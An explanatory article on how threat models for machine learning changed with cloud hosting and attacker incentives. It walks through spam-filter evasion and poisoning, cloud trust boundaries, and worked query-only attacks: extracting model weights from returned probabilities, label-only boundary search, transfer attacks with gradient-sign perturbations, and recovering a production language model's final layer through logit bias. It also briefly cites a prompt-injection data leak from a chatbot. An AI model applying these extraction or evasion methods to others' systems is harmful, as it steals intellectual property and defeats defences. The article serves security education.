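# How cloud services and attackers' motives changed threat models for machine learning

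## What is a threat model, and what did the first ones for machine learning assume?

A threat model describes what a system's owner needs to protect, who might attack the system, what those attackers want, and what they know and can do. Security engineers write one before choosing defences because a system can be safe from one attacker and vulnerable to another. For example, a mail filter that stops every bulk advertiser does not prevent an employee from copying the filter's files.

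Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so an attacker can also target the examples, the resulting model and the model's answers. Apart from some older theory, computer scientists began to describe such attackers formally around 2004, when the learning systems most exposed to hostile people were spam filters and network intrusion detectors. Since then, owners have moved models onto rented computers, sold access to them over the internet and built them into most industries. Some attackers now have far more money than a spammer. Later threat models still use the early vocabulary, but several of the early assumptions no longer hold.

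### One spam filter, taken apart

Suppose a company trains its own spam filter. Its engineers collect a few thousand old emails, mark each as spam or legitimate, and run a training algorithm that gives every word a number, called a weight. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail might get a weight of +2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten), and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail might get −2.3. The filter adds up the weights of the words in each new message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A large language model has billions of weights and does far more with them, but anyone who has the weights of either model can run it.

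An asset is anything an attacker may want or damage. A spam filter's assets are its correct decisions, the private mail in its training data, its weights, and the computer it runs on. Security people usually sort attackers' goals by what the attack harms. A spammer who wants one advertisement delivered attacks the filter's integrity. An attacker who floods the filter with confusing mail until the company switches it off attacks its availability, and one who wants to read the training mail attacks confidentiality.

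The other parts are the attacker's knowledge and capability. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish these as what an attacker can see and what an attacker can alter. The spammer knows little about the filter but can alter the text of the spam. An attacker who knows a model's weights and design has white-box access. One who can only send inputs and see outputs has query access, or black-box access. Companies that host models for others commonly grant query access through an API, which lets a customer's program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. White-box attackers are rarer, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, that researchers study them to test defences against the worst case.

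Four kinds of attack come up often. In evasion, the spammer alters a message so that the trained filter misclassifies it, for example by adding a paragraph of ordinary business prose. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data. If the company retrains on recent mail, an attacker can send spam full of words common in invoices, and the next version of the filter may start to block real invoices. In model extraction, the attacker uses the filter's answers to queries to reconstruct it or build a working copy. In inference, the attacker uses those answers to learn about the training data, such as whether it included a particular email.

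### The spammer as a player in a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled the contest between a spam filter and a spammer as a formal game. The spammer looks for the changes that bring a message's total under the threshold with the smallest loss of utility, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from a delivered message. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add about 20 words before the loss outweighed the gain. If a message were 6 points over the threshold and each innocent word took off 2.3, the spammer would need to add three words.

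They tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when nobody tampered with them. Once the simulated spammer could add words, it missed all 481. The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the spammer by also computing the probability that somebody produced each incoming message by altering a more obvious spam message. That filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

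The striking recovery from 481 to 93 rests on generous assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs exactly, the spammer knows the filter's weights, and nobody has tampered with the training data. In effect, the defender has correctly guessed how the attacker will behave. When the game ran for further rounds with the heaviest penalty for blocking real mail, it never settled. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they no longer indicated spam, the spammer used them again.

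In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. They gave efficient methods for reverse-engineering simple filters that add up weights. The programmer John Graham-Cumming had already described a similar attack at a 2004 conference on spam. He trained a second filter on feedback from the first, then used the second to find words that would get a message past the first.

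### From spam to a general scheme

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks in a way meant to apply to any learning system, with a network intrusion detector as the running example. It sorted them along three axes, giving eight kinds of attack. An attack is causative if it changes the training and exploratory if it only probes or exploits the finished model, which roughly separates poisoning from evasion. It is targeted if it aims at one particular input and indiscriminate if any error will do. It violates integrity if it lets an intrusion pass as normal traffic, and availability if it causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless.

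They also put a price on one of them. Picture a detector that treats recent normal traffic as a cloud of points, draws a sphere of fixed size around the average, and raises an alarm for anything outside. It retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who wants a certain intrusion to count as normal can feed in points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the intrusion, and so drag the average over step by step. If the detector starts with N genuine points and the attacker needs to shift the sphere by D times its radius, the number of poisoned points M must satisfy

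M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

With 1,000 genuine points, a shift of one radius takes at least 1,718 poisoned points and a shift of two radii at least 6,389. The calculation lets the attacker supply every new training point, so one who competes with genuine traffic would presumably need more. For the defender, a long history of clean data is itself a protection, because it makes the attack dearer. (Older theory had set a limit of another sort. As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved that a learner can hold its error rate to ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training data, which for a 10 percent error rate is about 9 percent.)

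Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, credit Barreno and colleagues with the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning, and point out that organisations then used machine learning mostly to spot anomalies on networks. That setting explains much of what the early work assumed. The organisation that owned the model also ran it. The attacker was an outsider who could reach the model only through its inputs, which were messages, network traffic and perhaps training data. The attacker's goal was usually to get a single item past the filter. In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, each spam that got through earned the attacker 20 units, and in the scheme of Barreno and colleagues, the attacker wanted an intrusion to raise no alarm. Even attackers who reverse-engineered a filter did so to get mail delivered, and hardly any attacker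 in this literature wanted the filter itself.

Barreno and colleagues noted that anyone with access to a public classifier can use it to test an intrusion in advance, and that the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs may reveal confidential information about the training set. But they mentioned these points only in passing, and their eight kinds of attack don't include theft of information.

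*SoK*, a survey of the field by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), described a threat model by its attack surface (the places where an attacker can interfere), the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's goals. The attack surface covered all the data processing, from the sensor that collects an input to the action that follows from the output. In a car that reads traffic signs, an attacker might alter the sign, the camera image, the model or the command to the brakes. The survey added breaches of confidentiality and privacy to the attacker's goals, and noted that a model's parameters may be highly valuable intellectual property. It also noted that white-box access was becoming less far-fetched, since companies were shrinking models to fit on smartphones, where a determined owner could reverse-engineer the models.

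The survey does not, however, cover who can get into the computers that hold the data and the model. That determines whether somebody can steal either one during training, but Papernot and colleagues set it aside as a "traditional access control problem". Nine years later, Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the platforms under AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. This is a reasonable way to divide work between two research fields, but an owner who copies it into a threat model will leave out attacks on a cloud provider's computers. Other lists do include attacks at this level. The eleven major attack types in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), include malicious code hidden in model files and an attack through a computer's memory hardware.

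### When an attack pays

A list of possible attacks does not tell an owner which to expect. For that, the useful idea in the early work is the spammer's arithmetic. Grosse and colleagues apply it to attacks on AI in general: people carry out an attack only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Allowing for attacks that fail and attackers who get caught, the condition becomes

p·G > C + q·L

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, C the cost of trying, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. The spammer of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which success is certain and nobody gets caught. G need not be money. Breier and colleagues list revenge, outrage and fame among attackers' motives, beside profit, espionage and sabotage, though the rule fits a businesslike attacker better than a furious one. Where several routes lead to the same goal, a rational attacker takes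 the cheapest, counting a poor chance of success as part of the price. In the formula, that is the route with the largest surplus of the left side over the right.

Suppose a spammer expects to make $500 if a campaign reaches one company's staff and to lose $5,000 if caught. The spammer can reword the message until it passes the company's spam filter, send it from the hijacked account of a supplier whose mail the filter always accepts, or bribe an engineer for the filter's weights. The numbers in the table are invented. The right half of the table is for a case where a cloud provider sells the same filter to 20 such companies.

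| Route | p·G, one company | C + q·L, one company | Surplus | p·G, cloud filter | C + q·L, cloud filter | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the message | 0.4 × 500 = 200 | 80 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 130 | 70 | 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000 | 300 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 550 | 5,450 |
| Hijack a supplier's account | 0.5 × 500 = 250 | 40 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 90 | 160 | 0.5 × 500 = 250 | 40 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 90 | 160 |
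| Bribe an engineer for the weights | 0.9 × 500 = 450 | 1,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,500 | −1,050 | 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 | 4,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 4,500 | 4,500 |

The spammer attacks the single company by hijacking the supplier's account, which does not require fooling the model. A company that had spent its whole budget on making the filter robust to rewording would still be exposed to this attack. The spammer does not use bribery, because the weights are worth less than the bribe.

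The cloud version changes nearly every term. G rises twentyfold, since one wording that beats the filter beats it everywhere. For rewording, p also rises, because the spammer can open an account and test wordings through the API before sending any real messages. C grows to cover the account, the test queries and the extra mail, but by much less than the gain. The chance of getting caught rises too, because the account leaves a payment record and a log of queries. The supplier's account still gives access to only one company. Bribery is now profitable, even at four times the price. If the provider limited test queries enough to cut rewording's chance of success to one half, bribery would be better than rewording.

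The table also keeps the spammer's goal fixed, but a cloud service gives attackers new goals. The filter is now a product, so a copy of it is worth money. The provider's machines also hold the mail of many tenants (customers whose work runs on those machines, often alongside other customers' work), so one break-in may reach several of them. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a shadow model to copy Proofpoint's email protection system, then used what they learned to get past the real one. The $5,000 figure for L applies only if somebody can find and punish the spammer. A spammer who signs up from abroad under a false name may lose only the account.

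## How did cloud services and wider adoption change who can reach a model?

A spammer had more to gain from beating a filter sold from the cloud than one used inside a single company. More people can also reach the cloud filter. An organisation with its own data centre owns everything from the building to the software. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that some responsibilities transfer to the provider when the organisation rents machines instead. The provider's staff also gain access to those machines, since they could hardly maintain them otherwise.

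### The filter leaves the building

Suppose the firm that built the filter now sells it and rents everything it needs to do so. It first copies its marked emails, which only its staff could read before, to rented storage. The provider's administrators may now be able to read them too, and so may anyone on the internet if the firm sets the permissions wrong. If the firm pays a contractor to mark more emails, the contractor's staff read private mail and also decide what the filter learns from it.

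To train the model, the firm loads the emails onto a rented processor. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but the processor normally has to read the emails unencrypted to learn from them. Whoever controls the machine could then copy or change the emails or the weights. Other tenants may be using the same hardware, and the firm depends on the provider to keep their work separate from its own. *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) reports that providers mostly protect data at this stage with confidential computing, which isolates the data inside the processor.

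The firm then saves the filter in a model registry, a store from which other programs fetch the current version. The registry holds the filter's weights as a file, so anyone who can read the registry can copy the whole filter, and anyone who can write to it can substitute another. Those people may include engineers from a partner that helps with the launch. If the firm built its filter on an outside supplier's model, the supplier had already influenced the weights before the firm received them.

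To serve the filter, a program loads the weights into memory and scores each message that arrives. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, treats training the model, serving it, and supplying the computers as separate roles, so three companies may be involved. The company that serves the filter handles the weights and every customer's mail.

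The API lets paying strangers query the filter as many times as they can afford. The developers who connect the API to a customer's mail server hold the key that identifies the customer, and a thief with that key could pose as the customer. Anyone who emails the customer also supplies an input to the filter without an account, as spammers did in 2004.

A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parties with different rights or interests. The filter inside the company had one important trust boundary, where mail came in. The rented filter has at least one at every step, and at each the company has to ask what the other party can read or change and whether anyone would notice. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that attacks on the computing around a model are often more practical than mathematical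 attacks on the model itself, provided the attacker has access. That access was hard to get when the filter ran in the company's own server room, but several outside parties may have it from the first day when the filter runs on rented machines.

Cloud providers' privacy guarantees do not yet fully account for wider access to models. Luqman and colleagues compared the guarantees of seven major cloud companies and found that those for models largely reuse definitions written for data. For example, a firm could keep its training mail encrypted throughout and still sell a mail filter whose outputs reveal some of that mail.

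### A provider that looks and a provider that tampers

Sharma and Chen (2020) point out in *Confidential Machine Learning on Untrusted Platforms* that cloud customers have no verifiable way to stop a provider from reading their data, so using a public cloud often means trusting the provider completely. Most of the research they survey tries to reduce the trust required. It usually assumes an "honest but curious" provider, which carries out each task as agreed but may look through the storage, messages and computations for private information. This assumption suits an established company that would not tamper with customers' work but might have an employee who looks at their data.

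Secret sharing is one defence that relies on the assumption that providers do not collude. Suppose a word occurs 7 times in one email and 5 times in another, and the firm wants the total without showing either count to anyone. It splits 7 into 4,310 and −4,303, and 5 into −982 and 987, choosing one number of each pair at random from a very large range. Provider A gets 4,310 and −982 and returns their sum, 3,328. Provider B gets −4,303 and 987 and returns −3,316. The firm adds the two sums and gets 12, while neither provider can work out the counts from its own numbers. Training also needs many multiplications, which require cryptography that takes much more computation. The protection disappears if the providers share their numbers with each other.

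A bolder snoop might add crafted records to the data, or secretly train on one person's records to see what the result reveals. Some of the methods account for these attacks too, but they still assume that the data and the finished model stay intact and that outsiders cannot break in.

*Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection* (Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) considers a cloud provider that tampers with the models it supplies. Factory machines or road sensors send readings to several machine-learning services, which train models and send them back. A dishonest service, working with the customer's competitors, returns a model that makes bad predictions. The proposed defence is to prefer the models that agree with the most others. This would presumably fail if most of the services were dishonest in the same way.

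Checking a single returned model is harder. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, added 2,100 noisy images to a training set of handwritten digits, increasing its size by 3 percent. The resulting network classified a poisoned 0 as an 8, but its overall accuracy fell by only 1.3 percent. A customer with a private set of test images might notice that loss, but only if they knew how accurate an untampered network should be.

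A large provider has little reason to sabotage one customer under the rule that p·G must exceed C + q·L, because L includes the business of all its other customers. An employee bribed by a competitor or an intruder in the provider's network has less to lose. Even an owner who trusts the company may therefore want to plan for tampering at the provider.

### How four parties make 15 threat models

Khalid and colleagues name four parties to a machine learning system: the cloud platform, the supplier of data and models, the manufacturer that builds the trained model into hardware, and the users. An owner may trust or distrust each of them, which gives 16 combinations. Fifteen of these are the possible threat models. In the remaining one, all four parties are trustworthy, so there is nothing to defend against.

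With n parties, there are 2^n − 1 combinations in which at least one party is untrustworthy. Three parties give seven combinations, and adding the cloud platform as a fourth gives 15. The platform is untrustworthy in all eight new combinations. Early work on spam filters mostly dealt with one of the 15, in which only the people who supply the inputs are hostile.

The number of threat models depends on how finely the parties and their behavior are divided. Khalid and colleagues call a cloud untrusted if the provider is hostile or if another client intercepts the work. If each of the four parties can be trustworthy, curious or tampering, there are 3^4 − 1 = 80 threat models. CoSAI lists eight roles in an AI system, which would give 255 threat models if each role were classed only as trusted or untrusted.

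Many of the 255 threat models would call for the same defences, so nobody needs to write them all. Combinations of parties matter when a defence against one party depends on another. Secret sharing protects against a curious provider A or a curious provider B, but not against both working together. A log of API queries can expose a customer who is copying the filter, unless an employee of the provider is working with that customer and deletes the log. An owner can find most of the dangerous combinations by asking who could switch off each defence.

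### Who is responsible for what

Providers and customers divide security work by contract, depending on what the customer rents. Microsoft sorts AI services into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Customers who buy a finished application are responsible for the least, and Microsoft, which sells such applications, recommends starting with one. Customers who rent bare machines are responsible for much more. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* assigns the hardware, the network and the software that separates tenants to the provider, but makes customers who run their own model responsible for its weights, for the API around it and for checking that nobody tampered with the model during deployment. If the model came from a third party, the customer also has to find out whether its maker is still responsible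 for its integrity.

In *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that customers often believe the provider is protecting things that are not the provider's responsibility. A companion NSA sheet attributes many cloud breaches to wrong settings in customers' own accounts. Much of the new exposure therefore comes from mistakes rather than from a disloyal provider.

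AI adds more suppliers to the chain, which creates more places for mistakes. CoSAI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after an attacker sends it text that overrides its instructions. CoSAI holds the model's maker responsible for how easily such text misleads the model, and the cloud provider for the isolation that contains the damage. The application's developer is responsible for checking inputs and keeping the chatbot away from personal data, and the organisation that deploys it is responsible for deciding which data it may reach. If these parties don't agree on who is responsible for what, CoSAI expects the model's maker to blame the configuration, the cloud provider to blame the customer and the developers to blame the model. Even if they do agree, the developer may be waiting for a rule about data access while the organisation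 assumes the software came with a safe one.

CoSAI's remedy is to name exactly one accountable party for every component, across five layers, but its own summary table does not do this for bare rented machines. The table assigns all five layers to the customer, who is fully accountable, and also lists the provider as owning and operating them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had published no division of responsibility for AI when CoSAI's framework came out in May 2026.

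Contracts determine who must fix a failure and perhaps who pays for it, but a threat model must identify who could cause one. A clause that makes the provider accountable for a file of weights does not stop the provider's staff from copying it. Nor does any contract cover employees who paste confidential documents into a chatbot their employer never approved. CoSAI calls this "shadow AI" and makes the employer accountable for detecting it.

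### Who uses AI, and what an attacker would want from them

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 53 percent of EU businesses, and 85 percent of large ones, bought cloud services in 2025. Most of that use has little to do with models. Email is the most common use, and EUbusiness' *53% of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* reports that only 28.2 percent of the businesses buying cloud services rented computing power to run their own software, or about 15 percent of all EU businesses. *Measuring cloud services use by businesses*, an OECD paper, cautions that such surveys do not show how heavily firms use the cloud or how much they spend on it.

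Use of AI is growing quickly from a lower base. According to Eurostat, the share of EU businesses using AI rose from 13 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports shares of over 60 percent in information and communication, 40 percent in professional and scientific services, 34 percent in electricity and other utilities, and generally under 12 percent in construction, transport and hospitality.

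Overall adoption is similar in the United States. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of businesses were using AI as of 3 May 2026. The share was 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. Since November 2025 the survey has asked about AI use in any business function rather than only in producing goods or services, so earlier figures are not comparable. The survey now counts a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot the same way as a bank that trains its own models.

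Counting firms equally also understates how much of the economy is exposed. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI, but 32 percent did when firms were weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), workers also reported the highest generative AI use in finance and professional services. The firms with the most to steal are therefore among the most likely to have a model that attackers could target.

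Attackers would want different things from different organizations. A criminal would most want a bank's fraud detector to miss fraud, much as a spammer wants a filter to miss spam, but the criminal gains far more from each success. In a hospital, patient records may matter more, because a patient cannot change a medical history the way a customer changes a card number. A provider that only reads data is already a serious threat to a hospital, while a bank may worry more about one that tampers with its system. A news company publishes most of its product, so an attacker might instead want its unpublished material and the names of its sources, or might try to manipulate the model that chooses which stories readers see.

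Regulation adds to the differences. CoSAI notes that US guidance on medical AI requires validation that traditional cloud models do not cover, and that a hospital without a clear division of responsibility cannot tell who validates a change to a model. Banks have similar difficulty assigning model risk when several vendors supply the parts.

A supplier may serve all these sectors at once. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024), 53 percent of the EU businesses that used AI in 2021 had bought ready-made commercial systems. If a supplier sells the same model to a florist and a bank, both the supplier and, in effect, the florist have to plan for the bank's attackers.

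### How much of this did the cloud cause?

Cloud computing, the use of AI and the value of models all grew over the same years, so we cannot tell from their timing which of them produced a given threat. A better test is to imagine changing one at a time and ask whether the threat would remain, for example if the model were moved back to its owner's machines, or if it were worth no more than a small company's spam filter.

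| Threat | Without rented machines? | With a model of little value? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion or poisoning through incoming data | Yes | Yes, if its decisions matter | Older than the cloud; wider use raises the gains |
| Provider reads or alters data or weights | No | Yes, if the data matter | Rented machines |
| Another tenant spies on the work | No | Yes, if the data matter | Rented machines |
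| Strangers probe the model through an API | Yes | Yes, but with less to gain | Selling access |
| An insider steals the weights | Yes | Hardly | Value of the model |

The cloud most clearly added two potential attackers to threat models, a provider that might snoop or tamper and another customer sharing the same hardware. Sharma and Chen trace research on confidential training to cloud computing, and Barreno and colleagues include neither attacker in their 2006 scheme. Firms that sent their data out for processing already had to trust another company's staff, but the cloud made this arrangement common.

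Cloud services made it much easier to sell access to a model through an API, but the exposure comes from selling access, not from using the cloud. If a firm sells queries to a model on a computer in its own basement, strangers can probe the model just as well. A firm can also train and run a model on rented machines without offering it to anyone. The exposure also has a precedent in the public classifiers that Barreno and colleagues mentioned.

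Smith and Ingram describe attackers as shifting from traditional aims, such as moving deeper into a network, to manipulating what an AI system produces. Spammers had this aim from the start. It is new for intruders who can already break into computers, because they now find models there whose outputs are worth altering. This is due more to wider adoption than to where the computers are located.

The risk that someone will steal a model's weights depends mostly on what they are worth, as the spammer's bribe did. A laboratory that spent a billion dollars on a model and kept it in its own locked building would be safe from other tenants on shared machines, but it would still have to plan for burglars and bribed engineers. Renting machines gives more people the chance to try to steal the weights, but it can also make theft harder, because a large provider may guard its buildings and networks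 better than a small firm can.

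## What can an attacker do with query access alone?

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the machine-learning company BigML were selling query access. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer could send inputs and receive predictions. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions, and Google set a minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries. An outsider could now query a model as an ordinary paying user while knowing little else about it, and researchers could calculate the cost of an attack from the listed prices.

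*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) bases its threat model on a user who can only query the model. This user might copy the model to stop paying for queries, to learn about its private training data, or to find inputs that evade it. Researchers have since assumed much the same attacker, although models have grown and some services now return less information per query.

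### Solving for the weights

Most of these services returned a probability along with each label, and Amazon gave it to 16 significant digits. For a logistic regression, a simple and very common model, those probabilities give away the weights. Like the spam filter, the model adds up weighted features, d of them here, plus a constant b. It then converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

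Anyone can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chooses each x and receives p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and b. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, provided that none of the equations follows from the others.

A spam filter might use two features, the number of times "prize" and the number of times "invoice" appear in a message. The attacker sends it three messages.

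| "prize" | "invoice" | Spam probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7858 | 1.3 | w₁ + b = 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0356 | −3.3 | w₂ + b = −3.3 |

So b is −1.0, "prize" has a weight of 2.3 and "invoice" has a weight of −2.3. The attacker can now plan a spam message without sending anything. Three mentions of "prize" give a total of 5.9. Adding two mentions of "invoice" lowers the total to 1.3, which is still a 79 percent probability of spam. A third mention lowers it to −1.0, which is a 27 percent probability.

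Tramèr and colleagues extracted several two-class logistic regressions this way. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price, no extraction would have cost more than 10 cents. The price depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. A service that hoped to recover the cost of an expensive training run through query fees could therefore lose the model to a customer who paid for a few dozen queries.

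If the model has several classes or is a small neural network, the equations are no longer linear. The attacker instead searches for weights that reproduce all the answers received, much as in ordinary training. Copying a network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs.

Decision trees need another method, because their output does not change smoothly with the input. A tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, which has its own label and confidence value. The confidence value is often unique, so it can identify the endpoint. An attacker changes one feature at a time and notes when the confidence value changes. If sizes of 41 to 60 all return one value and 61 returns another, the tree must test whether the size is above 60.

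The researchers then tried the attacks on two live services.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Incomes from a census | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on how people like steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

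Every copy matched its original on all the tested inputs. The digit model has ten classes, each with 64 pixel weights and a constant, so the algebra predicts the figure of 650. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, so the experiments show how much the services revealed, not that anyone had stolen a customer's model.

### When the service returns only labels

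A provider could round the probabilities or leave them out. Rounding to four decimal places, as in the spam example, made no difference to attacks on logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still worked much better than attacks that used labels alone.

Even a bare label gives away a little. Suppose the filter blocks one message and passes another. The attacker tries a point halfway between them, then halves the remaining distance again and again. Ten halvings locate the boundary between "spam" and "not spam" to about a thousandth of the original distance. On the boundary the total is zero, which is an equation like the ones above. Lowd and Meek had used this method against simple filters in 2005. (Labels never reveal the overall scale of the weights, since doubling all of them and the constant changes no decision. A copy works just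 as well without it.)

This took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average for two-class linear models, 50 times as many as with probabilities. At Google's minimum price, that many queries cost about a dollar. They also trained copies directly on the labels, choosing queries on which the current copy was least certain, and reached 99 percent agreement after 827 queries. Small neural networks required more queries. It took 108,200 per model, or about $54, to reach 99 percent agreement on ordinary inputs. The researchers doubted that this would save money compared with paying for predictions.

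Hiding the probabilities therefore raises C, the cost of trying, without making the attack impossible. The higher cost may be enough to protect a model that predicts how people like their steak, but a criminal who wants to get past a bank's fraud detector could easily afford a hundred times the price.

### A rough copy can fool the original

An attacker who only wants the model to give wrong answers can use a much less accurate copy of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used only the target's output labels to train a substitute, a local model that imitates the target just well enough to show where the target makes mistakes.

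The attackers started with 100 to 150 images of handwritten digits and used the target model to label them. They trained a substitute model on the labelled images, then made a new version of each image by changing it slightly in the way that would most affect the substitute's output. The target labelled the new images, and the attackers retrained the substitute on the enlarged collection. The collection doubled in each round, so 100 images became 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

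The researchers knew every weight of the substitute, so they could calculate how to mislead it. For an image x with correct label y, they used

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ c(x, y))

where c measures the substitute's error. The gradient ∇ₓ c shows, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error. The attacker moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction and sends the result to the target. This is a transfer attack, because it relies on a mistake carrying over from one model to another.

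With ε at 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the altered digits look dirty but people can still read them. MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained a network that classified about 95 percent of normal digits correctly, but it misclassified 84.24 percent of the altered ones. After 800 queries to each model, one hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19 percent of altered digits and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94 percent.

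The substitutes were poor copies. The one behind the MetaMind result classified only 81 percent of normal digits correctly. Another, which started from digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, classified 67 percent correctly, but images altered using it still fooled MetaMind's network 78.72 percent of the time. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that such mistakes carry over even between models trained by different techniques, so the attacker doesn't need to know which kind of model the target is.

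As in the work of Tramèr and colleagues, the researchers attacked models they had trained through the services, here on a public set of digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service Papernot and colleagues attacked hosted models trained on a user's own data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data. A success rate for small digit classifiers is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on such a product.

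Some defences of the time hid the directions in which a model is sensitive. They failed here because the attacker reads those directions from the substitute. Training the target on altered images worked better if the alterations were large enough. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on changes of 0.3, transferred changes of that size succeeded only 1.31 percent of the time. When they trained it on changes of 0.15, an attacker using 0.4 succeeded 71.25 percent of the time. The defender has to guess how much the attacker will change the input, as in the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues.

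### One layer of a production language model

For years nobody could apply the equation-solving idea to a commercial language model. In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used it to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

A language model picks its next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. It first condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden state. The last layer turns these into one score for each of the l tokens by multiplying the hidden state g by a matrix W with l rows and h columns:

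z = W g

The model then converts the scores in z into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, l is 32,000 and h is between 4,096 and 8,192. Each answer therefore contains tens of thousands of scores, but they all depend on the same few thousand numbers.

Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has three tokens with scores a, b and a + b. One prompt returns the scores (1, 2, 3) and another returns (4, 1, 5). A third returns (6, 5, 11), which is twice the first answer plus the second. Every later answer will also be a mixture of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the hidden dimension, h, is 2. The answers have three coordinates but all lie on one plane. With a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than h answers and uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to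 count the independent directions among them. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, this count was 2,047.

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, rather than every token's score. It also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to steer the model towards certain words. An attacker can add the same large bias to four tokens, so that they join the likeliest token in the top five. Converting scores to probabilities shifts all the log-probabilities in an answer by the same amount, so once the attacker subtracts the bias, the gaps between the five log-probabilities equal the gaps between the original scores. Repeating this for other tokens gives every token's score relative to the likeliest token's.

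The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every hidden dimension they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

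OpenAI had asked them not to publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently used the same property of the scores to estimate the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000 in queries.
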